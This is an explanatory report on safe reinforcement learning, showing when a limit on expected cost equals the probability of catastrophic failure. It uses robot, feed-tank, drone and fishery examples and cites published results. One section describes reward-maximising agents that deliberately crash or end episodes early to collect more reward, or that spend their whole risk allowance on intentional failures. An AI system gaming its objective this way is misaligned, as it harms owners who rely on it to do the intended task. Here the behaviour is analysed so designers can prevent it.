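# When expected-cost constraints bound the probability of catastrophic failure

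## Expected cost and failure probability: the two quantities

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to control something, such as a robot or a chemical plant, by trying actions, receiving numerical rewards, and shifting towards the actions that earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. Designers usually write such a limit as a ceiling on an expected cost, which is a tally of bad events averaged over all the ways a run could go. For catastrophes, however, they normally want to limit a probability. For example, they may want the robot to destroy itself on at most 1% of its missions. These are different quantities, and a ceiling on one is not in general a ceiling on the other. They are equal under fairly strict conditions. Failure has to be permanent and counted once, with a cost of 1, and costs have to be summed over the whole mission without discounting.

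### A robot, its states and its policy

At each time step, the robot is in some state (perhaps its position, speed and battery charge), takes an action, and moves to a new state. This move is called a transition. The robot chooses its actions according to a policy. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) defines a policy as the probability of each action given the current state. The full sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory. Every transition involves chance, so one policy produces many different trajectories, and every "expected" quantity below is an average over them.

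A Markov decision process (MDP) is this set-up with the added assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) point out in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that knowing the path to the current state therefore does not change these probabilities. The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because the designer chooses what goes into the state and can include facts about the past.

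In a constrained MDP, every transition has one or more costs as well as a reward. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within their limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls the policies that meet these limits the feasible policy set, and traces the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman.

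From here on, the example is a robot that has the same chance of a fatal failure, p = 1/10,000, on every step until it fails. Its owner accepts a risk limit δ of 1% per mission. Real hazards vary with the state and the action, so the choice of policy affects the risk, but a constant hazard keeps the arithmetic short. One can think of p as the hazard under one particular policy, which a slower and more careful policy would lower.

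### Three ways of adding up cost

Write c(t) for the cost on transition number t, and E[…] for an expected value. The simplest sum is the total over an episode of T transitions:

E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)]

The discounted total multiplies later costs by powers of a discount factor γ, a number below 1, and usually runs on without end:

E[c(1) + γ·c(2) + γ²·c(3) + …]

And the long-run average is the expected cost per step as the number of steps N grows without limit:

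lim (N → ∞) (1/N) · E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N)]

The undiscounted total suits a task with a known end. Over an endless run it typically grows to infinity, and *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives this as the reason for using a discounted sum or an average instead. Discounting keeps the sum finite by shrinking the weight of later costs towards zero. At γ = 0.99, a cost on transition 101 is counted at 37% of its full amount. Averaging keeps the result finite by dividing the total by the number of transitions.

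The three numbers are on different scales. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) uses the letter b for both the average-cost limit and the discounted-cost limit. The shared notation is fine, but setting both limits to the same value would be a mistake, because a cost of 1 on every step has a long-run average of 1 and, at γ = 0.99, a discounted total of 100.

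Discounting is close to a default in this literature. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists the limit on expected cumulative cost among the most popular formulations, and its version requires a discount factor strictly below 1. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate cumulative limits with an electric car that must reach a charger without using more energy than its battery holds. Their formula for the expected sum also includes a discount factor, but in this example the factor has to equal 1, because a kilowatt-hour drains the battery equally early or late in the trip.

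### Failure, and when it happens

The failure set consists of the states that count as catastrophic failure. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), for example, defines an error state as one where control ends with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or anything outside it. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode once temperature or pressure passes some threshold.

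Such states are absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves one it has entered. In the model, time may continue after the explosion, with the process staying in the same state and collecting zero reward. Many unsafe states are not absorbing. For example, a warehouse robot that strays into a walkway reserved for people can drive out again.

An indicator cost represents an event as a cost that is 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. An entry cost is an indicator for the first transition into failure. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) uses one for a drone that has to meet a ground vehicle. Moving from a non-failure state into the failure state costs 1, every other move costs 0, and the expected sum must not exceed δ. A per-step cost is an indicator applied at every step, equal to 1 whenever the state is unsafe. Wachi and colleagues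 use this form for what they call a state constraint. The expected value of a single indicator is the probability of its event, but the expected sum of several indicators need not equal the probability that at least one of their events happens.

The failure time τ is the index of the transition on which the robot first fails, or infinity if it never fails. The event that the robot fails within T steps is then τ ≤ T.

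For the example robot the probability of that event takes two lines. The robot gets through any one step with probability 1 − p. To get through T steps it has to get through every one of them, which has probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, so

P(τ ≤ T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

| Mission length T | Failure probability at p = 1/10,000 | Largest p that meets a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | about 1.0% | about 1 in 9,950 |
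| 1,000 steps | 9.5% | about 1 in 99,500 |
| 10,000 steps | 63% | about 1 in 995,000 |

The longest mission this robot can fly under its owner's 1% limit on failure probability is 100 steps, which carries a 0.995% chance of failure. The robot lasts 10,000 steps on average before it fails, but nearly two in three robots fail during a mission of that length, and half fail by about step 6,900.

Multiplying p by T gives the expected number of failures if the robot were replaced immediately after each one. Used as an estimate of the probability of failure, the product gives 1%, 10% and 100%. This is nearly exact for the short mission but much too high for the long one, because it also counts failures that would have occurred after the robot was destroyed.

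### When the count and the probability disagree

Suppose now that the robot survives its unsafe steps, as in the walkway example, and compare two policies under a per-step cost. Policy A almost always keeps clear, but on 1% of missions it gets stuck in the walkway for 100 steps. Policy B cuts a corner on half of its missions and spends exactly one step in the walkway each time. The expected number of unsafe steps is

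A: 0.01 × 100 = 1

B: 0.50 × 1 = 0.5

while the probability of at least one unsafe step is 1% for A and 50% for B. A ceiling of 0.5 on the expected count admits B and rejects A. A ceiling of 1% on the probability admits A and rejects B. So the choice of quantity reverses the ranking, and no adjustment of the threshold will repair that: any ceiling on the count that lets A through lets B through as well.

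The right ranking depends on whether each unsafe step adds to the harm. If every step in the walkway is a separate chance of hitting someone, A is the worse policy and the count is the better measure. If the first unsafe step does all the damage, B is fifty times worse.

The expected count of unsafe steps is the probability that a mission has any unsafe step, multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps on missions that have at least one. That average is 100 for A and 1 for B, which explains the gap. It can't be below 1, so the probability of any unsafe step is at most the expected count, as Wachi and colleagues note. A small count guarantees a small probability, but a large count doesn't guarantee a large probability. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) compare the two limits for robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and state that the limits "are not equivalent".

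Regulators use both quantities. The US rules for rocket launches, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, limit the expected number of casualties among the general public to 1 × 10⁻⁴, and each member's probability of becoming a casualty to 1 × 10⁻⁶ per launch. A launch with a one-in-a-million chance of 100 casualties and a launch with a one-in-10,000 chance of a single casualty are both exactly at the limit on expected casualties, although the chance that anyone gets hurt is a hundred times higher in the second case.

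### Why designers want the two to coincide

People responsible for a risk tend to think of it as a probability. Mestres and colleagues observe that many robot safety requirements naturally take this form, such as a cap on the chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information* (2020) makes the same point about reliability engineering, which often focuses on the probability of failure over a system's operating life. Kushwaha and colleagues list the risks of spacecraft crashes, falls by legged robots, patient deaths, bankruptcies and blackouts.

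Geibel and Wysotzki propose maximising the plant's yield subject to a separate threshold on the probability of entering an error state. They object to replacing this threshold with a large negative reward for failure, because the policy would generally avoid an explosion but the probability of one would remain unknown. They also think it inappropriate to combine human lives and the plant's yield in a single number.

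The solution methods, on the other hand, work with expected sums. The expected total cost from the current state equals the expected cost of the next transition plus the expected total from the state it leads to. Reinforcement learning algorithms already use this recursion for rewards, and it works for additive costs too. They can also combine the two into a single signal, reward minus λ times cost, and adjust λ until the policy meets the limit. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the popularity of expected-cost limits, but note that it requires reward and cost to share a discount factor. This requirement matters here because designers commonly discount reward, while the cost must be undiscounted to represent a probability. For small problems with known transition probabilities, Kushwaha and colleagues show that a constrained MDP reduces to a linear program, a standard type of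 optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

The probability of at least one unsafe step can't be written as an expected sum of per-step costs using only the original state. An unsafe step on transition 50 adds to that probability only if the run had no earlier unsafe step, and the current state may not record whether it did. Wachi and colleagues call constraining the probability directly "quite challenging" and report that most earlier work approximates the problem or makes extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues do train policies directly under limits on any bounded function of the whole trajectory, including probabilities. But most of the theory and ready-made algorithms are for expected sums, so a designer who can express the failure probability as an expected sum can use them. Geibel and Wysotzki proved that this is possible when failure is permanent and the cost is charged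 on entering the failure state.

### Four decisions, in order

Whoever sets such a limit, or has to judge someone else's, faces four decisions, and each depends on the one before.

The first step is to define failure by deciding which states belong in the failure set and checking that the process cannot leave them. If the set includes damage to the robot but omits injury to bystanders, even a perfect calculation bounds the wrong probability.

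The next decision is whether to charge the cost of a failure once, on entry, or at every step spent in the failure state. The two can look almost identical in code, but their sums can differ widely, as the walkway policies show.

The designer then has to choose the span over which to measure the probability of failure. The launch criteria apply to each launch, which for an orbital flight runs from liftoff to orbital insertion. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator on aircraft systems, instead includes a method for calculating an average probability per flight hour. The example robot meets a 1% limit per 100 steps, but the same behaviour gives it a 63% chance of failure over 10,000 steps.

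The discount is the easiest to overlook, because software often supplies one by default. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the discounted sum of entry costs as "essentially" the probability of failure. With a discount factor below 1, every failure after the first transition counts for less than 1, so the sum is smaller than the probability of failure.

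## Writing a cost whose expectation is the failure probability

A designer can write the constraint in five steps:

1. List the states that count as catastrophic failure.
2. Make failure permanent, so that no run can fail twice.
3. Charge a cost of 1 on the transition that enters the failure set, and 0 on every other transition.
4. Add up the costs over all T transitions of the mission, without discounting.
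5. Limit the expected total to δ, the largest failure probability that the owner accepts.

In symbols:

E[c(1) + c(2) + … + c(T)] ≤ δ

The limit does not always appear on the right-hand side. Mestres and colleagues subtract δ/(T + 1) from the cost at each of the T + 1 states in an episode and require an expected total of at most 0. Over the episode the subtractions add up to δ, so a reviewer who sees a limit of zero has to look inside the cost to find the risk it allows. (They charge every unsafe state and not just the first, which makes their constraint stricter than a limit of δ on the probability.)

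### Why the two quantities are equal

The total cost C of a single run that starts outside the failure set is 0 if the robot never fails, because every transition then costs 0. If the robot first fails on transition τ, that transition costs 1 and the others cost 0, so C = 1. The earlier transitions cost 0 because the robot has not failed yet, and the later ones cost 0 because the robot never leaves the failure set and so cannot enter it again.

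C is therefore always 0 or 1, and it is 1 on exactly those runs that contain a failure. The mean of such a variable is its probability of being 1:

E[C] = 0 · P(C = 0) + 1 · P(C = 1) = P(τ ≤ T)

The equality is exact for large risks as well as small ones, so a policy keeps the left-hand side below δ if and only if it keeps the right-hand side below δ.

One can also take the expectation of the sum term by term. The expected cost of transition t is the probability that the first failure happens on that transition. A run has at most one first failure, so these probabilities add up to the probability that the run ever fails. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses this argument, with an extra bit of state that marks the first violation.

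The argument doesn't use the Markov property or the transition probabilities, and it holds even if the policy acts at random or depends on the whole history. These details matter when searching for a good policy, but they don't affect what the constraint means.

The argument does need a total of exactly 1 for every failed run, and each departure from the five steps changes that total:

| If the designer instead… | a failed run costs… | and a limit of δ becomes… |
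|---|---|---|
| lets a run fail again | the number of failures | too strict |
| charges every step spent in failure | T − τ + 1 | too strict |
| charges k for a failure | k | a limit of δ/k on the probability |
| discounts later costs | γ^(τ−1) | too loose |
| stops adding before the mission ends | 0, if it fails late | too loose |
| divides the total by T | 1/T | a limit of Tδ on the probability |

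Discounting and early cut-offs are the dangerous mistakes because they allow policies whose failure probability exceeds δ. A failure cost other than 1 is harmless if the limit is scaled by the same factor. For example, a cost of 100 with a limit of 1 gives the same constraint as a cost of 1 with a limit of 0.01.

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints*, deliberately count violations because a count gives the learning algorithm more information than a yes or no. They then place their requirement on the probability that the count is zero, treating each episode as a yes-or-no trial. This also limits the probability of failure, but the constraint is no longer a limit on an expected sum.

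### Two routes to the same goal

Suppose a robot can take a short route of 10 steps, with a 0.2% chance of fatal failure on each, or a long route of 20 steps, with a 0.05% chance on each. Every step takes one unit of time, and δ is 1%.

On the short route the first transition has an expected cost of 0.002. The second has an expected cost of 0.998 × 0.002 = 0.001996, since the robot has to survive the first step in order to fail on the second. Adding up all the terms for each route gives

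short: 1 − 0.998^10 = 1.98%

long: 1 − 0.9995^20 = 0.995%

Only the long route meets the limit, although the short one takes half the time.

A designer could also have reached the long route by adding a penalty for failure, measured in units of time. If we ignore the steps that failed runs skip by ending early, the long route is better only when the penalty is above about 1,013. Calculating this threshold requires both routes' failure probabilities, whereas the constraint requires only the 1% limit. A designer who guesses that a penalty of 500 is severe enough gets the short route, which fails with probability 1.98%.

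### Geibel and Wysotzki's construction

Geibel and Wysotzki prove the equality in a 2005 article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which builds on Geibel's 2001 definition of risk. They call states in the failure set error states, and define the risk of a state x under a policy as the probability that a run from x ever reaches an error state. The equality holds even though their sum has no fixed end, because the total is still 0 or 1. Runs can also end in terminal states that are not error states, such as goals.

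They add a bookkeeping state, η, to the model. Every terminal state, good or bad, transitions to η, and the process stays there. Moving from an error state to η costs 1, and every other transition costs 0. In Proposition 4.1, they use the 0-or-1 argument above to prove that the risk of x is the expected sum of these costs from x, with a discount factor of 1.

The charge comes when the run leaves the error state, one transition later than in the five steps, because a run can start in an error state. Such a run has risk 1 by definition, and charging it on leaving gives the correct total of 1. Charging on entry would give 0, because the run never enters the failure set.

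This also affects the algorithms, which compute a state's risk from the risks of the states that can follow it. If the charge falls on leaving an error state, that state has a future cost of 1, which carries back to the states before it. If the charge falls on entry, the error state has a future cost of 0, and the transition into it adds the 1. Both conventions are correct, but code that mixes them will count each failure twice or miss it altogether. Charging on leaving also requires one extra transition at the end of a finite mission, so that the sum includes the charge for a failure on the last step.

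Later work uses both versions. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* cites Proposition 4.1 but assigns the cost on entry to the failure state, which is valid for a drone that never takes off with an empty battery. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) splits failure into two states and assigns a cost of 1 in only one of them, which a run visits at most once.

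### A grid world and a feed tank

Geibel and Wysotzki tried the constraint on two problems. The smaller is a grid of 6 × 6 squares, in which the eleven squares along two adjoining edges are error states. One goal is just inside the corner where these edges meet, next to the error states, and the other is in the opposite corner of the grid. The agent moves one square at a time, but with probability 0.21 it slips in one of the three directions it did not choose. If the three are equally likely, a step alongside one of these edges has a 7% risk of entering an error state, and two such steps have a 13.5% risk. The constraint limited the risk to 13% from each of the 25 squares that are not error states.

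Reaching a goal earned a reward of 1, discounted at γ = 0.9 so that arriving earlier earned more reward. The risk was not discounted. The algorithm maximised a weight times the expected reward, minus the risk. It started with a weight of 0, which gives the safest policy, and raised the weight until the risk from some square was about to exceed the limit.

The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. From the square at (3, 3), for example, it headed for the more distant goal. A policy that ignored risk had a value of 0.46, about 4% more, but exceeded the 13% limit when starting from two of the squares. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, where it found an intermediate policy that kept all 25 squares within the limit. Because the values differ so little, the grid is a check that the method works but provides little evidence of how much reward is lost by imposing a limit.

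The feed tank, a more informative example, supplies a distillation column that runs best on a steady flow of 0.8. Over 16 time steps, the average inflow falls from 1.8 to 0.2 and then recovers to 1.2, with random variation around these values. The controller picks one of 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05 and tries to keep the sum of squared deviations from 0.8 small. The tank's level starts at 0.4, and the constraint limits the probability that it leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75 at any time during the run. Neither the deviations nor the risk is discounted.

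An outflow fixed at 0.8 has zero deviation on every run. A method that defines risk as variability of the reward therefore assigns it no risk, however poorly it controls the level. Geibel and Wysotzki tested such a method and found that changing its risk setting did not affect the result.

For comparison, they used a process-engineering method by Li and colleagues (2002), which fixes all 16 outflows in advance. They trained one controller that does the same and another that reacts to the tank level. The figures are squared deviations from the ideal flow, so lower is better. The trained controllers' figures are averages over ten training runs.

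| Controller | Limit of 20% | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Trained, fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
| Trained, reacts to the level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The reacting controller did best, but it also had information that the others lacked. Neither fixed plan was better at both risk levels, since the trained one did better at 20% and worse at 10%. Halving the permitted risk multiplied the reacting controller's deviation by 2.6.

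A harder version of the task added limits on the concentrations of two substances. The safest policy the algorithm found still failed on 6.2% of runs, so with a δ of 5% it would have found no acceptable policy. Because the algorithm starts by looking for the safest policy it can find, the designer learns this at the start.

### Ending the episode at the first failure

A crashed drone stays down, but a tank recovers after its level strays, and a warehouse robot recovers after entering the walkway. If the owner still regards the first such event as the catastrophe, the designer has to make it permanent in the model, either by ending the episode there or by letting the process continue and recording the failure in a flag that stays set.

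*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode at the first violation. The paper argues that this speeds up learning because there are fewer policies to search and bad runs are shorter. It also argues that an agent needn't learn what to do after a violation, because an ideal policy never commits one. That argument assumes a risk limit of zero. With δ at 1%, one mission in a hundred may fail, and what the robot does next can matter a great deal. *CaT* (2024), on walking robots, objects that a robot learns nothing about recovery if every violation ends the episode. Its method instead removes future reward with a probability that grows with the size of the violation. That may well train better robots, but a graded probability of ending can't replace the entry cost, which records failure as 0 or 1.

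Ending the episode at failure can also make failure the way to get the most reward. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and a robot has a safe route of 20 steps to its goal. If it can end the episode by driving off the loading dock on its first step, its total reward is −1 instead of −20, so a policy that only maximises reward will always drive off the dock. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised agent that knows its environment. The agent seeks certain immediate death when all rewards are negative and some action offers it, and avoids such a death when rewards are never negative. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the effect on a simulated pendulum and says earlier literature had not emphasised the danger enough.

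A risk limit caps this behaviour without removing the motive for it. With δ = 1%, the robot can drive off the dock on 1% of its missions and take the safe route on the rest:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 19.81

This is better than 20, so the optimal policy uses the entire risk allowance on deliberate crashes, even though a risk-free route is available. The policy satisfies the constraint, but the owner loses one robot in a hundred to save about a fifth of a step per mission.

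The drone study may contain a real case. Its planner minimises expected travel time, and in its model travel time stops accumulating when the battery is empty. Under limits of 1%, 20% and 50%, the drone failed on 0.975%, 20.1% and 49.7% of simulated flights, close to the limit each time. That alone proves little, since riskier routes might be faster. But when the limit rose from 20% to 50%, the average time for completed routes fell only from 10,418 to 10,404 seconds, which is too little to justify about 30 more failures per hundred flights. The planner's gain more likely comes from the travel time that isn't counted after a failure.

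The usual remedy is an alive bonus, a fixed reward for each step survived. The bonus has to exceed the cost of a step, so the robot gets more reward by taking longer. With a bonus of 2 and a step cost of 1, the 20-step route returns 20 and a 10-step route returns 10. A cleaner fix for the dock example is to penalize a failed run for the steps it skipped, so that it also costs 20. This penalty belongs in the reward, because the entry cost has to stay at 1 for its expectation to equal the failure probability.

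In the feed tank, Geibel and Wysotzki could end the run at the first violation without distorting the reward. Once the level is out of bounds, further violations do not count, so the controller could hold the outflow at 0.8 for the rest of the run with zero deviation, which gives the same total reward as stopping.

The problem can occur even if no episode stops early. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the simulation continue after a violation but reduces the weight of later rewards. If those rewards are negative, reducing their weight is again an advantage. A reviewer therefore has to read the objective, because full-length episodes in the logs don't show whether the problem is present.

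### Keeping a failure flag

A failure flag f is one extra bit of state. It starts at 0, switches to 1 at the first failure and stays there, while the rest of the process runs on. The entry cost is the change in the flag:

c(t) = f(t) − f(t−1)

Adding these up cancels every value except the last and the first, which leaves f(T) − f(0). For a run that starts safely, f(0) = 0, so the total cost is the final value of the flag.

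*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) uses the same bit with its values reversed, so that it is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise. The mean of its final value is then the probability that the whole run is safe. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) proves by induction that the final value is 1 exactly when every state of the run was safe.

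The flag doesn't change the reward, so if a robot fails on step 1, the reward still counts the remaining 19 steps. But once the flag is on, the run can't incur any further failure cost, and the optimal policy stops taking precautions. Schmid and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated vehicle that has to stay out of a restricted area with probability 0.9. They compare their policy with one from an older method, which adds a cost for every step in the area. Both policies meet the requirement. A vehicle that enters the area leaves as fast as possible under the older policy, but continues through it under theirs because it has already incurred the only failure cost. This lowers the average running cost from 7,580 to 7,260.

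The second example is a fishery, where the aim is to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above 13 units with a probability of at least 75%. The policy with the flag catches 130.1 units, against 121.7 with repeated charges, partly by fishing out whatever remains when the stock is already in serious danger. The policy with repeated charges also crashes the stock through heavy fishing, but only near the end.

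The paper calls such policies potentially "controversial". According to the paper, the formulation suits systems that return to their starting state after each run, repeat the run indefinitely, and have nothing further to protect once they have broken the constraint. The last condition needs checking because it holds for a sealed container that a single breach ruins, but not for a robot in a walkway full of people, who still need protection after the first collision. For the robot, the designer needs a separate limit on later failures.

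*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) changes the objective so that only runs without a violation count towards performance. In its simplest test environment, failed runs cost 0.96 on average under the standard policy and 6.85 under the new one, while safe runs cost 16.38 and 16.23. The overall averages, 9.84 and 12.53, imply that roughly four runs in ten failed under either policy. The standard policy therefore has the lower overall average mostly because its failed runs have low costs, and its safe runs cost slightly more. An owner who has no use for a failed mission, even a low-cost one, should prefer the new objective.

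### What the policy and the cost estimate need to see

The flag has to be part of the state that the policy and the cost estimate depend on. Keeping it inside the simulator and using it only to assign the cost is not enough.

Suppose half of the robots that reach a certain junction have already strayed into the walkway, and the others each have a 4% chance of straying later. The expected future cost at the junction is 4% with the flag off and 0 with the flag on. An estimate that doesn't take the flag as an input will converge to the average, 2%. The algorithm will then use half the true risk when it chooses actions for the robots that haven't yet strayed.

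The policy needs the flag for a similar reason. Without it, the robot has to act the same way at the junction whether or not it has already failed, so it may give up reward for precautions that the constraint no longer requires. Schmid and colleagues show that an optimal policy in general depends on this flag. If the flag is hidden, the expected cost still equals the failure probability, because the total cost of each run is still 0 or 1, but the policy will be worse or training will rely on wrong estimates. This problem does not arise when the episode ends at failure, because the robot then makes all its choices before failing.

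The same goes for anything else that affects the remaining risk. In a mission of fixed length, one such thing is the number of steps left, and Geibel and Wysotzki include the time in their tank's state. Other factors are easy to leave out. Their controller with fixed outflows never observes the level, but its state must include more than the time, because the tank is more likely to overflow if the outflow has been zero since the start. They had to add all past outflows to the state, which had 15 dimensions by the last step.

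### An average over starting states

The expectation in the constraint is an average over everything that varies between runs, and this usually includes the starting state. Suppose one mission in a hundred starts on ice and has a 10% chance of failure, while the others have none. The overall failure probability is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.1%

This is a tenth of what a 1% limit allows. The constraint would still hold even if every mission that starts on ice failed. The overall failure probability also depends on how often each start occurs. If winter makes one start in ten icy, it rises to 1% under the same policy.

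The average also includes the policy's own random choices. In the example with two routes, the long route's 0.995% risk is slightly under the limit, so a policy could take the short route, with its 1.98% risk, on about one mission in 200 and still meet the limit. The drone planner also randomizes. At one point on the route, when the battery is down to 20%, the drone under the 1% limit flies to the ground vehicle to recharge with probability 0.997 and carries on with probability 0.003. Carrying on brings a failure probability of at least 20%, but the drone does it rarely enough to stay within the limit.

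Geibel and Wysotzki instead require the risk to be at most the threshold from every starting state in a set that the designer chooses. The set can contain one state, as with the tank, or all 25 safe squares of the grid. In the grid, the policy that ignored risk exceeded the limit from only two squares, so it might well have met a limit on the average risk over all 25.

Under the stricter form, the more starting states the set contains, the more likely it is that no policy satisfies all the limits. Even when some policies do, there may be no best one among those that always take the same action in the same state, because the best action can depend on where the run began. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and imposes a safety condition on each state, averaging only the reward over starting states. But its condition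 concerns which states are safe and does not limit a probability.

Designers who can't manage a separate limit for every start can still limit the failure probability for particular groups of starts, because a constrained MDP allows several costs. For the icy starts, the designer adds a second entry cost that applies only to missions that began on ice, and limits its expected total to δ times the share of such missions, here 1% × 1/100 = 0.0001. Dividing both sides by that share gives a failure probability of at most 1% for missions that start on ice. The state then needs one more bit to record whether the mission began on ice.

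## When unsafe steps are counted, or failures can repeat

Many designers use a per-step cost instead of a failure flag and limit the expected total cost. For a robot that can drive back out of a walkway, the total is the number of unsafe steps. A small limit on the expected number also limits the probability of entering the walkway, which is usually well below that limit. A failure flag gives the probability exactly but adds no cost for later failures.

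### From the expected count to the probability

Write N for the number of unsafe steps in a run, and m for its mean over the runs that have any. Runs with N = 0 add nothing to the expected count, so

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · m

and, since m is at least 1,

P(N ≥ 1) = E[N] / m ≤ E[N]

Wachi and colleagues derive the same inequality from the individual steps. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum of each step's probability of being unsafe, and that sum is E[N]. They call the limit on E[N] a conservative approximation, meaning that every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the probability limit.

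A designer who wants a failure probability of at most δ can therefore limit the expected count to δ, but this is too strict by a factor of m. Suppose the robot stays in the walkway for 100 steps whenever it strays there. A limit of 0.01 on the expected count then allows it to stray on only one mission in 10,000, although the owner would accept one in 100. Schmid and colleagues note that approximations of this kind are especially conservative over long horizons. One reason is that a longer run leaves more time for unsafe steps to accumulate.

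Raising the limit to correct for this works only if the designer knows a minimum for m that holds for every policy. For example, if the robot physically needs at least 10 steps to get out of the walkway, and a mission never ends before it is out, a limit of 10δ is valid. Multiplying the limit by m itself, which would give a limit of 1 here, doesn't work because m depends on the policy, and training changes the policy. A limit of 1 also admits a robot that spends a single step in the walkway on every mission, in which case m is 1 and the probability of entering the walkway is 100%.

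A limit of 1 or more on the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], therefore gives no bound on the probability of an unsafe step. It still bounds the probability of many unsafe steps in one run. A run with at least k unsafe steps adds at least k to the count, so P(N ≥ k) is at most E[N]/k. Under a limit of 1, at most one run in 100 has 100 or more unsafe steps.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected-cost limit doesn't distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. They propose measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive unsafe steps. This separates a robot that gets stuck from one with many brief lapses, but it doesn't give the probability of failure. Of the two walkway policies from the start of the report, one has 100 consecutive unsafe steps on 1% of missions and the other has a single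 unsafe step on 50%. The longest unsafe stretch averages 1 step for the first policy and 0.5 for the second, the same as their expected counts of unsafe steps.

### The same bound written as an average

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the whole run stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. Their constraint, however, is on the average probability of being safe across all T + 1 states in a run of T transitions.

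Requiring an average of 1 − δ isn't enough. With δ = 5% and T = 200, it leaves room for about 10 unsafe states in every run. Paternain and colleagues therefore tighten the requirement to

average safety ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1)

which is 99.975% in this example. According to their Theorem 1, every policy that meets this threshold is (1 − δ)-safe. They derive it from a more general lemma, which they also use for discounted sums, but for a run of fixed length the proof is short. Multiplying both sides by T + 1 gives an expected number of safe states of at least T + 1 − δ. The expected number of unsafe states is then at most δ, and so is the probability of having any. The theorem is the inequality P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] in different notation, and it is too strict by the same factor m.

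The theorem also shows that some policy meets the threshold if at least one policy has a whole-run failure probability of at most δ/(T + 1), or 0.025% in the example. Such a policy passes even if its failed runs are unsafe in all 201 states. A policy whose failed runs are unsafe only briefly can pass with a much higher failure probability, up to δ if no run has more than one unsafe state.

### How much reward the count limit gives up

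Some of the policies that the count limit needlessly excludes may earn more reward. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on the loss. If R(count) and R(prob) are the best rewards achievable when the expected count and the failure probability, respectively, are at most δ, then

R(count) ≤ R(prob) ≤ R(count) + λδT/(T + 1)

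Here λ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the required average safety falls, evaluated at the count limit.

The proof uses the fact that the probability limit is looser than requiring average safety of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1) and stricter than requiring at least 1 − δ. These thresholds differ by δT/(T + 1). Lowering the threshold brings diminishing returns, so moving from the strict one to the loose one gains at most λ times the difference. Moving from the strict threshold to the probability limit can't gain more than that. The result assumes that training can produce or closely approximate any policy. Chen and colleagues also warn that λ depends on δ and is large when the safety requirement is hard to meet.

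An example shows when the bound is informative. Suppose a shortcut through the walkway earns 1 extra unit of reward and always takes m unsafe steps, and the robot can take it on any share of its missions. The probability limit allows the shortcut on a share δ of missions and the count limit on a share δ/m. The true loss is therefore δ(1 − 1/m). The bound comes to δT/m, because λ is (T + 1)/m. With δ = 5% and T = 200:

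| Unsafe steps per shortcut (m) | True loss of reward | Chen and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.04975 | 0.05 |

The bound is nearly exact when a failed run is unsafe at every step. It is useless when the run is unsafe only briefly, because the shortcut can never yield more than 1 unit per mission.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two constraints in simulation. In a navigation task with five obstacles, they trained policies with various fixed weights on safety and measured the share of 500 runs that avoided every obstacle. In their fairest comparison, between policies with the same measured safety, those trained on the whole-run probability earned more reward overall.

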